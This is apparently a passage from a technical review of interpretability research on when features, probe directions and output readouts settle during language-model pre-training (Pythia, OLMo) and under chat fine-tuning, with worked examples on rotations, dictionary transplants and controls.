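Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate dictionaries at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using four layers of each model. The dictionaries shared no strengths, and none started from a previous checkpoint's weights. The researchers matched latents one to one between neighbouring checkpoints by the correlation between their activation strengths on 20,000 tokens, and accepted matches with a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a latent as persistent if it remained stable in this sense at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0.

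The study found 51 persistent features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. Thirty-seven of the 51 were present by step 1,000, and the firing patterns of the persistent features were already close to their final form. But their decoder columns were still almost unrelated to the final columns, and approached them gradually over the rest of training.

This supports the finding that directions settle later than meanings, but the firing patterns look constant partly because the researchers chose features whose firing patterns stayed similar. They did not select features by direction. The 51 features are only about 2% of the 2,408 active latents in the dictionaries for the final checkpoint, and they are not typical, because features that respond to many different tokens were far more likely to persist.

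The low cosine similarities may also partly come from the dictionaries. Each dictionary for Pythia-160M had about 49,000 latents but was trained on at most 256,000 activations. Ghosh and colleagues found that most latents still hadn't settled after far more training, so the columns could differ between checkpoints even if the network hadn't changed. Stecher and colleagues report similar numbers of persistent features with other random starts and with longer training. This supports the existence of a persistent group, but it doesn't measure how much of the apparent turning comes from the dictionaries.

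Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, also trained separate dictionaries but didn't try to follow individual latents. They used six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter Japanese and English model and labelled 100 latents from each checkpoint by hand. Latents for single tokens became more common up to the middle of training, and latents for broader concepts became more common after that. At step 10,000, for example, one latent responded to the English word "known" and another to the Japanese word for equipment. At the end of training, one responded to definitions in both languages.

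This supports the order of development that Xu and colleagues describe, without linking the dictionaries. However, at step 100 Inaba and colleagues found mostly uninterpretable latents, where the other studies would lead us to expect many token-level ones. Depth may explain the difference, because Inaba and colleagues used the twelfth of 24 layers, and Ge and colleagues found that features from the untrained network are most common in the first two layers.

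### Gradual or sudden

Xu and colleagues found smooth development, which seems to conflict with a sharp turn near step 1,000. Part of the difference is the time scale. A change that takes 1,000 steps looks sudden over the whole run because it fills only 0.7% of training, but it consists of 1,000 separate updates. There are also no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so the checkpoints can't show whether the turn took 50 steps or 1,000.

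The studies also measure different things. The smooth curves show how similar the activations are across a feature's strongest examples, while the sharp turn is in the directions of decoder columns. The tokens that belong to a concept could gather slowly while the directions change quickly. Starting each dictionary from the previous one may also smooth out a sudden change, whereas a crosscoder can have unrelated columns for neighbouring checkpoints without penalty.

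Individual features don't all follow the average either. Ge and colleagues found that some emerge abruptly and others slowly. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, mostly emerged between steps 10,000 and 100,000. When a language model rated 100 features for complexity, the more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, which explains about a tenth of the variation in when features peaked.

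Features seem to start emerging near step 1,000 in other training runs too. Ge and colleagues found the same timing in two copies of Pythia-160M with different random initializations and in a GPT-2 model from Stanford. They also found it when they trained the crosscoder on a different collection of texts, or on only 16 checkpoints. These checks concern when features emerge. They don't show that a second crosscoder would find the same features with the same turns, because Ge and colleagues varied the random initialization of the network but not of the crosscoder.

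All the models are small or medium-sized, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and most of the analyses cover only one layer or a few. The choice of models is limited because Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 were released without intermediate checkpoints, and the checkpoints for OLMo and BLOOM start too late to show the turn. Crosscoders also need more compute as the number of checkpoints grows. Tracking can fail even when checkpoints are available. In a small GPT-2 model, Xu and colleagues could follow features reliably only from a later point in training, because the activations for unrelated tokens became almost parallel early on.

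## Early directions put back into the finished model: whether the turning matters

A feature's direction can turn during training without changing what the network computes. Suppose an activation is x = (3, 1) and a feature has the direction (1, 0). The feature's reading is the dot product of the two, which is 3. If training rotates all activations by 90 degrees, x becomes (−1, 3) and the feature's direction becomes (0, 1). The reading is still 3, although the cosine similarity between the old and new directions is 0. A probe that still uses the old direction now gives −1.

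The low cosine similarities between Pythia's checkpoints, including the turn near step 1,000, could therefore mean that the features changed or only that the network's coordinates did. When Stecher and colleagues put directions from step 1,000 back into the finished model, its predictions got much worse, but a pure change of coordinates would have had the same effect.

### Rotating a transformer without changing its output

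Yao and colleagues call a change to a network's weights function-preserving if the network still gives the same output for every input. They argue that if such a change alters a measurement, the measurement describes one particular set of weights and not the function that the weights compute.

Rotating the residual stream can be such a change. Suppose one block of a transformer computes F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is a non-linear function applied to each neuron. Let Q be a rotation, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix. If we replace x with Qx, W_in with W_inQᵀ and W_out with QW_out, the block computes

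QW_out σ(W_inQᵀQx) = QF(x),

which is its old output, rotated. Adding this to Qx gives Q(x + F(x)), so the next block also receives a rotated version of its old input. As *ARO* (2026) points out, the word vectors, every layer and the output matrix must share the same Q, because they all read from or write to the same stream.

Transformers also normalise the activations before each block. RMSNorm divides an activation by its root mean square, which a rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm, which Pythia uses, first subtracts the average of the coordinates. For example, subtracting the average turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), and rotating by 90 degrees then gives (1, 1). Rotating first gives (−1, 3), and subtracting the average then gives (−2, 2), so the order matters. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026)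 describe how to move the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, after which any rotation works. Even without this step, the subtraction removes only the component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so one can still rotate freely in the other 767 of Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions.

Such a rotation preserves angles within a checkpoint but not angles between directions at different checkpoints, because one network can be rotated without the other. So a cosine between checkpoints is the kind of measurement Yao and colleagues warn about. They accept the objection that training produces one set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model. But a more general conclusion requires showing that the geometry is stable across seeds and training runs.

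### Why training does not treat all coordinates alike

Every rotated copy of a network has the same loss, so reducing the loss does not favor rotation, but rotation can still happen by chance. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) describes a small model of the olfactory system whose representations kept drifting after training, with no measurable change in performance. The random choice of training examples was enough to cause the drift. In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a linear decoder fitted at the start of a random walk among linear networks quickly became inaccurate, even though the networks all computed the same function.

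Language models, however, are mostly trained with Adam, an optimiser whose steps depend on the choice of coordinates. Adam divides the gradient for each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so its first step changes every weight that has a nonzero gradient by the same amount, the learning rate η. If the gradient is (5, 0), the step has length η and lies along the first axis. Turning the coordinates by 53 degrees makes the gradient (3, 4). The step is then η along both axes, so it lies at 45 degrees instead of 53 and is 1.41 times as long. Turning them by 90 degrees would make no difference, because that only reorders the coordinates and flips a sign.

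Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this on pairs of small transformers that learned addition modulo 47. The two copies in a pair computed the same function at the start, but one had its query and key weights rotated within each attention head. For the control pairs, Singh instead changed one copy's weights by about one part in ten million. After one step with Adam, the copies in a rotated pair differed by about 10,000 times as much as those in a control pair. By the end of training, the products of the query and key weights, which a rotation doesn't affect, differed by 56% within the rotated pairs. With plain gradient descent, the rotated pairs differed no more than the controls. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random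 rotation of all their parameters.

So a rotated network behaves the same as the original until training continues. The choice of axes then affects training, which should also leave a trace in the residual stream, and de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues found a small one (*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, 2026). They took pairs of Pythia models that differed in random seed and data order, and matched each axis in one model to the most correlated axis in the other. They then randomly rotated one model's activations and matched again. Before training, the average correlation was only 0.003 higher for the original axes than for the rotated ones, which was not significant. By step 143,000 the difference was 0.014, and most of the increase came after about step 30,000.

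If features could rotate freely, separate runs would not be expected to agree on their axes, so something ties features to the axes, even if only weakly. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may be the cause but did not test this. Whatever the cause, it could turn feature directions late in training by moving them towards the axes.

### Latents matched by the tokens they respond to

Stecher and colleagues matched latents between checkpoints by the correlation of their activation strengths. For example, if an early latent has strengths 0, 4, 0, 2 and 0 on five tokens, and a late one has 0, 2, 0, 1 and 0, their correlation is 1, even though the late latent's strengths are half as large. The calculation doesn't use the latents' decoder columns. A rotation can't affect such a match because, as Yao and colleagues show, rotating a dictionary's encoder and decoder along with the activations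 leaves the strengths and the reconstruction error unchanged.

In each Pythia model, roughly 50 latents kept a match at most checkpoints. Their firing patterns had settled by step 1,000, long before their decoder columns did. In the first layer measured in the smaller model, many of these latents respond to stray pieces of characters that the tokeniser has split. In the second, some respond to legal boilerplate or to nouns for causes.

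Stecher and colleagues also tried to use latents' behaviour at step 1,000 to predict which would be persistent. A classifier reached an AUROC of 0.80 in the smaller model, mainly because latents that respond to many different tokens are more likely to last. But only four of the 37 latents it rated highest were persistent, which is about nine times better than chance. The classifier used only properties of the firing pattern, so the result doesn't show that directions would have predicted worse.

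### What the transplant cost

For the transplant, Stecher and colleagues replaced the persistent latents' columns in the final dictionaries with columns from step 1,000. They then measured how much the model's loss increased, in nats. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so an increase of 0.90 nats divides this probability by about 2.5 on average. Brackets show 95% intervals where Stecher and colleagues give them.

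| Change to the final dictionaries | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent latents removed | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Their decoder columns replaced with those from step 1,000 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Their encoder rows replaced with those from step 1,000 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Equally broad latents that did not persist removed | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |

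The old columns were about as harmful as having no latents at all, and in the larger model they seem to have been worse. This is what one would expect from geometry. Suppose a latent adds zd to the reconstruction, where z is its strength and d its column, of length 1. Removing it causes a squared error of z². Replacing d with another column d′ of length 1 causes an error of

z²‖d − d′‖² = z²(2 − 2c),

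where c is the cosine similarity between d and d′. If the two are perpendicular, the error is 2z², twice as large as after removal. The replacement does less damage than removal only if c is above 0.5. The loss in nats isn't proportional to this error, but a transplant that costs more than removal is no surprise. A random column would probably do about as badly, and testing one would show whether the early columns are of any use to the finished model.

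Stecher and colleagues conclude that adjusting the decoder directions accounts for the largest share of these latents' importance. But the increases in loss can't be shares of a total, because in the smaller model the decoder and encoder swaps together add 1.54 nats, while removing the latents adds 0.90. The encoder result also makes the early firing patterns look more dependent on direction. If the old rows still responded to the right tokens in the finished model, swapping them in should have raised the loss only slightly. They more likely give wrong readings, like the probe that gave −1. A misplaced row can also push other latents out of the 32 that the dictionary allows to be active.

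The transplant in the smaller model may reveal very little about directions that a person could name, because the increase in loss seems to come mainly from latents that are hard to label. Stecher and colleagues had a language model label the 51 persistent latents of Pythia-160M. Removing the 19 with low-confidence labels, mostly pieces of characters and formatting marks, raised the loss by 0.91 nats (interval 0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, including those for legal boilerplate and causes, raised it by 0.001 nats (interval −0.31 to 0.17).

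### How far to trust the early columns

The transplant is harder to interpret because the dictionaries were trained separately and briefly. Stecher and colleagues used roughly a fortieth of the smallest amount of data that Gerasimov and colleagues tested when measuring how dictionaries with different seeds come to agree. In the most favourable setting of *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), only about 64% of latents were stable across seeds even after 1 billion tokens. So an early column may be useless in the finished model because the dictionary had not settled, rather than because the network's feature has turned since.

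Fourteen of the 51 persistent latents in the smaller model, and 20 of the 49 in the larger one, had not yet appeared at step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues do not explain which early column they transplanted for these latents.

In Pythia-160M, the method failed at layer 11. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents there fell from 612 to 39, and the layer contributed no persistent latents. At the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction made the model's predictions worse than replacing them with their average. Training the dictionary on ten times more data didn't bring the missing latents back. The increases in the table are relative to a model that already runs on reconstructions. If those reconstructions included layer 11, the smaller model's predictions were already degraded before the experiment began.

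The larger model's results are more convincing because its intervals are narrower and it has no such failure. Removing persistent latents from it clearly hurts performance more than removing similar latents that did not persist, whereas the two intervals for the smaller model overlap. Stecher and colleagues repeated parts of the study with other random starts, but only to count persistent latents and measure the effect of removing them. The transplant still needs to be replicated, in larger models and with dictionaries trained for much longer.

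### Whether a shared rotation could explain the result

Suppose the only change after step 1,000 was a 90-degree rotation of the residual stream, as in the first example. In the finished network, a feature of strength 3 would add (0, 3) to the activation. The transplant adds (3, 0) instead, so a later layer that reads the feature along (0, 1) gets 0. It also gets a false reading of 3 for whatever the finished network represents along (1, 0). The transplant would therefore do damage even though the rotation had not changed the computation.

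To check for this, one can record both checkpoints' activations on the same tokens, subtract each checkpoint's average and look for the rotation R that makes

‖Rh_early − h_late‖²

as small as possible, summed over all tokens. This is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. One adds up the matrices h_early h_lateᵀ over the tokens and factors the sum as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries. The best R is then VUᵀ, which may include a reflection. The next step is to rotate the early columns by R and repeat the transplant, using texts that played no part in the fitting.

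For a general linear map, probes and steering vectors need different conversions, but under an orthogonal map the two give the same vector, as Sadeghi and Becker note. The same R should therefore repair both the decoder and the encoder swap. It should also work at every layer, since all layers share the residual stream. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Test | The whole network rotated | Features turned separately | The dictionaries differ by chance |
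|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant early columns | Large cost | Large cost | Large cost |
| Rotate them by R first | Small cost | Large cost | Large cost |
| Transplant columns from a second dictionary for the finished model | Small cost | Small cost | Large cost |
| Compare the angles between columns at each checkpoint | Same angles | Different angles | Different angles |

Stecher and colleagues report only the first test, for which all three explanations predict the same result. The last test needs no further training, because they already have the columns.

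Studies of separately trained models make a shared rotation plausible. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares small transformers that differed only in random seed. A dictionary from one model reconstructed the others' activations worse than a constant would have, but after a single rotation it explained almost as much variance as in its own model. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared language models from different families. For each word, they computed the direction in a layer that most increases a model's tendency to write that word. A rotation fitted on 6,000 words carried the directions for 300 other words into another model, where they steered 92% as well as directions carried by the best linear map.

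But a rotation doesn't always work. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) describes an attempt to transfer a dictionary from Qwen2.5-1.5B to a version trained further on mathematics. With a fitted rotation, the squared error was 1.115 times the variance of the activations, compared with 0.301 on the original model. The fit gives most weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot, so it may be wrong for directions in which they vary less. A failed repair in Pythia would therefore not prove that features turned separately.

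Some of Stecher and colleagues' measurements suggest that Pythia did more than rotate. They computed the effective rank of the activations, which indicates how many directions the variance is spread over. For two directions, it is 2 if they have equal variance and about 1.4 if one has 90% of it. A rotation leaves this number unchanged, but it fell between step 10,000 and the end of training in all eight layers they measured. It fell from 220 to 55 in layer 5 of the smaller model, and from 160 to 6 in layer 11 of the larger one. A few directions with very large activations could account for much of this fall, and the remaining features might still have turned together. A shared rotation could therefore explain part of the low cosines and part of the harm done by the transplant, but it can't account for the whole change between these checkpoints.

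### What a feature responds to and where it points

Firing patterns are better than directions for following a feature between checkpoints, because they don't depend on the coordinates. The direction (1, 0) at step 1,000 and the same direction at the end of training may belong to different features. But a matching firing pattern doesn't guarantee that the network uses the feature in the same way. More than a third of Pythia-160M's persistent latents were already weakly active before training, when the network couldn't have been using them to predict anything. A latent for plural nouns might respond to the same words at two checkpoints but make plural verbs more likely only at the second.

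Comparing a latent's column with its earlier version is a poor test of whether its effect has changed. Murphy and Brostow note that a change of coordinates preserves the dot product between a displacement and its readout vector. One can therefore compute the dot products of the latent's column at each checkpoint with that checkpoint's own vectors for "have" and "has". If the difference between the two dot products stays the same, the latent's direct effect on the choice between those words has lasted, however far the column has turned. Measuring its effect through later layers requires steering each checkpoint with its own column.

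Reading or steering a particular checkpoint requires the feature's direction at that checkpoint. A probe or steering vector from step 1,000 would have to be refitted for the finished model, even if the model has distinguished the same inputs all along.

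## Grammar and harmfulness: named concepts followed from checkpoint to checkpoint

With labelled examples, researchers don't have to match latents between checkpoints. The subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is always labelled plural, so they can train a new probe on the same sentences at each checkpoint and know that it is trained to detect the same concept.

One could say the network has learned the concept at any of three points in training: when a probe can decode it from the activations, when the probe's direction stops changing, or when the model's output reflects it, for example by continuing "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is".

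### One activation, two output matrices

After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B gives "is" a higher score than "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When He et al. multiplied that checkpoint's last activation for this prompt by the output matrix from the end of training, "are" scored higher.

A word's score is h · w, where h is the last activation and w the word's row in the output matrix. Training changes both, so between two checkpoints the score changes by

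Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

The first term comes from the activation, the second from the output matrix and the third from both changing together. To compare two words, we can replace w with the difference between their rows, u = w_are − w_is. If h = (2, 1) and u = (−1, 1), then h · u = −1, so "is" scores higher. Suppose training changes h to (3, 1) and u to (1, 1). The dot product becomes 4, an increase of 5, of which −1 comes from the activation, 4 from the output matrix and 2 from both. We can find only the total from the scores alone. To find the matrix's contribution, we can combine the old activation with the new matrix, which gives 3, an increase of 4. He et al. call this a readout swap.

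On 320 prompts of this kind, the step-1,000 matrix scored the correct verb higher in 80.0% of cases and the final matrix did so in 92.5%. This suggests that the activations already contained the subject's number and that the early matrix decoded it less accurately. But accuracy fell to 56.6% when He and colleagues first rotated the final matrix to match the early one as closely as possible, so the gain depends on the choice of coordinates. If the coordinates had only rotated between the two checkpoints, this step should have helped. However, they fitted the rotation to the whole vocabulary, so it may have misaligned the difference between "are" and "is", the only one that matters here.

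Swaps on ordinary text survive the rotation better, but most of that text is in languages that Pythia rarely saw. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 matrix reduced the loss by 1.50 nats for step-256 activations and by 0.15 nats for step-512 activations. Only 2.3% of the scored tokens were English. On English alone, the best swap reduced the loss by about 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 nats at step 512.

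### Decodable at step 512, expressed later

He and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the last activations at each checkpoint. A concept is decodable if the probe can detect it. It is expressed if the model's own output matrix gives the right answer a higher score than the wrong one. Guessing gives 50% on both measures.

| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own output, step 512 | Own output, step 2,000 | Own output, end |
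|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% | 79% |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns such as "herself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% | 99% |

At step 512, a probe can decode almost perfectly whether the subject is singular or plural in the first three rows, but the models' own outputs are no better than chance. For pronouns, the probe and the output improve together.

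For "The keys to the cabinet", the output matrices from other intermediate checkpoints did no better on the step-512 activations, and the best result was 49%. Changing the matrix alone was therefore probably not enough. The activations also had to change, until the difference between singular and plural subjects aligned with the difference between "are" and "is". In Pythia-6.9B this had happened by step 1,000, the next checkpoint tested, so the length of the delay is uncertain.

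A probe can outperform a model's own answers without showing that the model has learned something it can't yet express. At the end of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe identified the greater of two numbers in a prompt with 100% accuracy, while the model's own answers were right 63% of the time. But a probe on the untrained network reached 86%. The same numbers appear in the probe's training and test prompts, so the probe can learn a value for each number without the network comparing them. On the agreement prompts, however, probes score near chance when given the untrained network's activations, only a list of the prompt's tokens, or random numbers in place of activations.

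The test for expression is also lenient because it compares only two words. At the end of training, Pythia-6.9B gave the right verb a higher score than the wrong one for 75% of prompts like "The author that admires the senators", but the right verb was never the model's most likely next word.

### Changes in the output matrix

If the output matrix is still changing quickly, a date based on the model's answers may partly reflect when the matrix changed. To find out when the matrix changes most, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to its rows at 32 checkpoints. They then combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, including changes in the columns' lengths and directions, into a score that is high only when several measures are high at once.

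In all three Pythia models tested, the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. He and colleagues recomputed the score after shifting each of the six measures in time independently, and found that such a strong peak was unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005 in two models and 0.04 in the third). In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaked after 1 to 3% of the first training stage, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12). With simpler measures that don't use a dictionary, the largest movement in Pythia appeared slightly earlier, by step 256 or 512.

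The rows also carry more information about word meaning around this time. He and colleagues trained probes to tell from a word's row whether the word belongs to one of 35 categories, such as nouns for animals. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy rose from 50% to 87% over training, and all 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000. The final accuracy was still 84% when the probe was never trained on one variant of a word, such as "dog", and tested on another, such as "Dog".

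This period overlaps with the turn in feature directions near step 1,000 and with the improvement in agreement, but the overlap doesn't show that the output matrix determines when a concept is expressed. He and colleagues therefore trained small models of 31 million parameters from the same starting weights, on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Three of the models differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix.

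| Learning rate of the output matrix | Step at which the median feature peaks | Output catches up with the probe by |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the usual rate | 128 | Step 2,048 |
| Usual rate | 64 | Step 1,024 |
| Four times the usual rate | 32 | Step 1,024 |

The probe in this experiment predicted which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, and its prediction was compared with the class of the token to which the model gave the highest probability. Before step 1,024, the gap between probe and output was larger in models whose output matrix learned more slowly. In the slowest model, replacing the step-256 output matrix with the one from step 512 reduced the loss by 0.91 nats, and this gain remained after the rotation that had removed the gain for agreement. In the fastest model, each checkpoint worked best with its own output matrix.

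So the learning rate of the output matrix can change when a model expresses something. Early on, the fastest model's loss was 2.08 nats lower than the slowest model's, but by the end of the runs the models' losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. A fourth run, with half the usual learning-rate warm-up, had the same median peak as the usual run. But He and colleagues trained each model only once, and the output matrix makes up about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. Changing the learning rate also affects the activations during training, and frequency classes are a much simpler property than whether a subject is singular or plural.

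### Parts of speech and the training loss

Training may make a concept decodable by acting on the directions that represent it. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 12 concepts, including parts of speech, in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. At each of 19 checkpoints, they trained a linear probe to distinguish 16 parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The probe's weights span a subspace of k = 15 dimensions, out of d = 1,024 in Pythia-410M.

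They then computed the gradient g of the next-token loss with respect to the activation, which indicates how the loss would change if the activation moved slightly in any direction. If the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the probe's subspace, the subspace's share of the squared gradient, added up over many tokens, is

share = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖².

A random subspace would have an average share of k/d of the squared gradient, or about 1.5% here. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the real subspace's share by k/d and take log₂ of the result. They subtract the same quantity for a control probe, trained on labels assigned to words at random, and call the difference Concept Energy. If the real subspace has 3% of the squared gradient and the control subspace, which has the same number of dimensions, has 2%, the Concept Energy is log₂(3/2), or 0.58. For parts of speech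 in Pythia-410M, the median Concept Energy from step 64 onwards was 0.38, so the real subspace had about 1.3 times the control's share.

Wang and colleagues compared the first clear peak in this measure with the steepest rise in decodability, which they measured as the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's. For parts of speech, the two coincided in Pythia-410M, at about steps 480 and 490, and the peak came slightly later in Pythia-1B. They also coincided in Pythia-410M when the two measurements used probes trained on separate halves of the sentences. If training has to act on a subspace before the concept becomes decodable, the peak should have come first.

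Parts of speech were an exception, as the peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. But this result depends on using the first peak, and nearly half of the single-layer curves have more than one. Using the highest point instead lowers the counts to 8 and 7, and using the step by which half of the total Concept Energy has accumulated lowers them to 4 in each model. An early peak is also hard to interpret because the subspace comes from a probe, which doesn't identify a reliable subspace when the concept is barely decodable.

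Concept Energy doesn't date the model's use of a concept either, and Wang and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence of use. For subject number in Pythia-410M, they measured the output separately:

| Event | Estimated step |
|---|---|
| Steepest rise in decodability | 297 |
| First peak in Concept Energy | 357 |
| Steepest rise in the model's accuracy on agreement | 1,414 |

The first two are too close together to put in order. The third means only that accuracy rose fastest between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000. The sentences given to the probe also differed from those given to the model. Still, the order agrees with He and colleagues' results in larger models. The probe reached 93% accuracy on its sentences, compared with 84.7% for guessing the verb's number from the word just before it, so the probe did more than recognise that word.

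A concept can also remain decodable from a model's activations after the model's output has stopped following it. Pythia-410M's predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 256, and Pythia-1B's at step 128. Both models' predictions then moved away from these frequencies, as expected when a model learns to use context, but a probe could still read how common a token was from the activations.

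### Harmful prompts in an untrained network

Subject number is well suited to probing because one can write singular and plural prompts that are otherwise nearly identical, but harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in many other ways. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace followed harmfulness through 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, whose first training stage lasted at least 900,000 steps. For each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence, hate speech and privacy violations, they computed the mean difference between 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones from another collection.

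Near the start of training, the directions already separated new harmful and harmless prompts with a very high AUROC. Even a random network's activations depend on the words in the prompt, so if certain words occur mostly in the harmful prompts, the difference in mean activations will reflect those words.

Maruyama and Pace therefore had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. For some kinds of harm, the early AUROC fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed close to its maximum even in the untrained network, so some other difference must have remained.

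Pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one that had the same sentence structure solved most of the problem. The untrained network then scored near chance, and the score rose over training much as one would expect if the network were learning the concept. When the harmless prompts also differed in structure, the high early scores returned. Those scores had apparently depended on the form of the sentences as well as the words.

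Shuffling the labels could not have revealed this. Maruyama and Pace shuffled them 20 times and got an average AUROC of 0.51, close to chance. Because shuffling breaks the labels' connection to both vocabulary and harm, this result shows that the method doesn't find differences where there are none, but not whether the difference it found was in vocabulary or in harm.

### When a direction settles

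Maruyama and Pace also compared the direction for general harmfulness between checkpoints. The cosine similarity between two checkpoints' directions declined gradually as the checkpoints got further apart in training, with sharper drops at a few points. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) proposes such sudden changes as a sign that steering is about to start working, though only as a rule of thumb.

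A direction can be useful at other checkpoints before it stops turning completely. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 separated harmful from harmless prompts throughout pre-training but did worse after chat training. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards also worked after chat training. The chat model's final direction, in turn, worked on earlier checkpoints starting from about step 80,000. This suggests that a reusable direction exists by step 80,000, long after the AUROC first became high.

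However, this comparison used the original test prompts, which differ in vocabulary. Even the direction from the untrained network gave a high AUROC at later checkpoints. Single runs with shuffled labels also varied increasingly as training went on, and some gave a high AUROC by chance. A transferred direction should therefore outperform directions from shuffled labels on matched prompts before one concludes that it has settled.

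Some of the turning may be shared by all directions. The angle between the direction for each kind of harm and the direction for harmfulness in general changed sharply in the first few thousand steps, then stayed roughly the same even though the general direction kept turning. A rotation of the whole activation space would turn the directions while preserving the angles between them. But Maruyama and Pace computed every direction by subtracting an average for harmless prompts drawn from the same collection, which gives the directions a common component. If that component is large, the angles will stay similar whether or not the space rotates. They did not test whether a single rotation could explain the changes.

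Some evidence suggests that the output directions for subject number are in place early in training. He and colleagues took the eight features of Pythia-1B's final output matrix that contributed most to choosing the right verb. Removing these directions from the step-1,000 activations changed the activations' length by at most 1% but reduced the accuracy of the model's own step-1,000 output from 78.1% to 50.0%. So the early output already depended on directions taken from the end-of-training matrix. This would explain why the final matrix worked well on the early activations without a rotation and badly with one.

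A feature direction may continue to change after pre-training ends. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.72 between a probe direction in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo base model and the corresponding direction after further training.

### Which controls separate the dates

Each date needs its own control, because a different kind of error can shift it.

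| Date | What can shift it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The concept becomes decodable | Differences in wording or format | Train the same probe on the untrained network and test it on matched texts |
| The direction settles | Estimation error, or a rotation of the whole space | Compare directions from two halves of the examples at one checkpoint, then fit a rotation on unrelated text |
| The output expresses the concept | Changes in the output matrix | Keep the activations fixed and swap the matrix, with and without a rotation |

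None of these studies measured all three dates for one concept in one model. Maruyama and Pace come close for harmfulness, because they also steered the finished chat model with the direction from each checkpoint. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards changed how often the model refused requests, while the earliest ones mostly made its answers incoherent. These results show when in training the directions become able to steer the finished model, but not when the checkpoints themselves began to use harmfulness.

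The missing date for subject number in Pythia would be easy to measure because the probes already exist at every checkpoint. It would only require computing the cosine similarities between them and applying the controls in the table.

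## From base model to chat model: directions under fine-tuning

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then turn it into a chat model by training it further on conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. This second stage, called fine-tuning, changes the weights, so a direction that researchers labelled in the base model may mean something else in the chat model. Relabelling directions for every fine-tuned version would take a lot of work, which makes it tempting to reuse the old ones.

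In 2024, Kissane and colleagues reported that dictionaries trained on base models can usually reconstruct the activations of chat models fine-tuned from them. They attributed this to the similarity between the two models' activations. But good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents have kept their meanings, because the same activation can represent different things in two models.

### Base dictionaries on six chat models

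In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) compared the base and chat versions of six models: two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For three layers of each base model, they trained a TopK dictionary on 2 billion tokens of ordinary text. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token.

They then changed the texts and the model one at a time. Giving the base model conversations instead of ordinary text raised the share of variance that the dictionaries left unexplained by about 5%. Replacing the base model with the chat model added another 2 to 3%, so the change of text had a larger effect than the fine-tuning. If a dictionary had left 20% unexplained, a 5% increase could mean 25% or 21%, and the paper doesn't specify which. The Qwen dictionaries hardly got worse, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already seen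 many conversations.

To test whether similar activations explain the transfer, Galichin and colleagues gave both versions of a model the same text and kept only the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were 13 to 17% of the tokens, depending on the layer. For each one they computed

squared error of the dictionary on the chat activation / squared distance between the chat and base activations.

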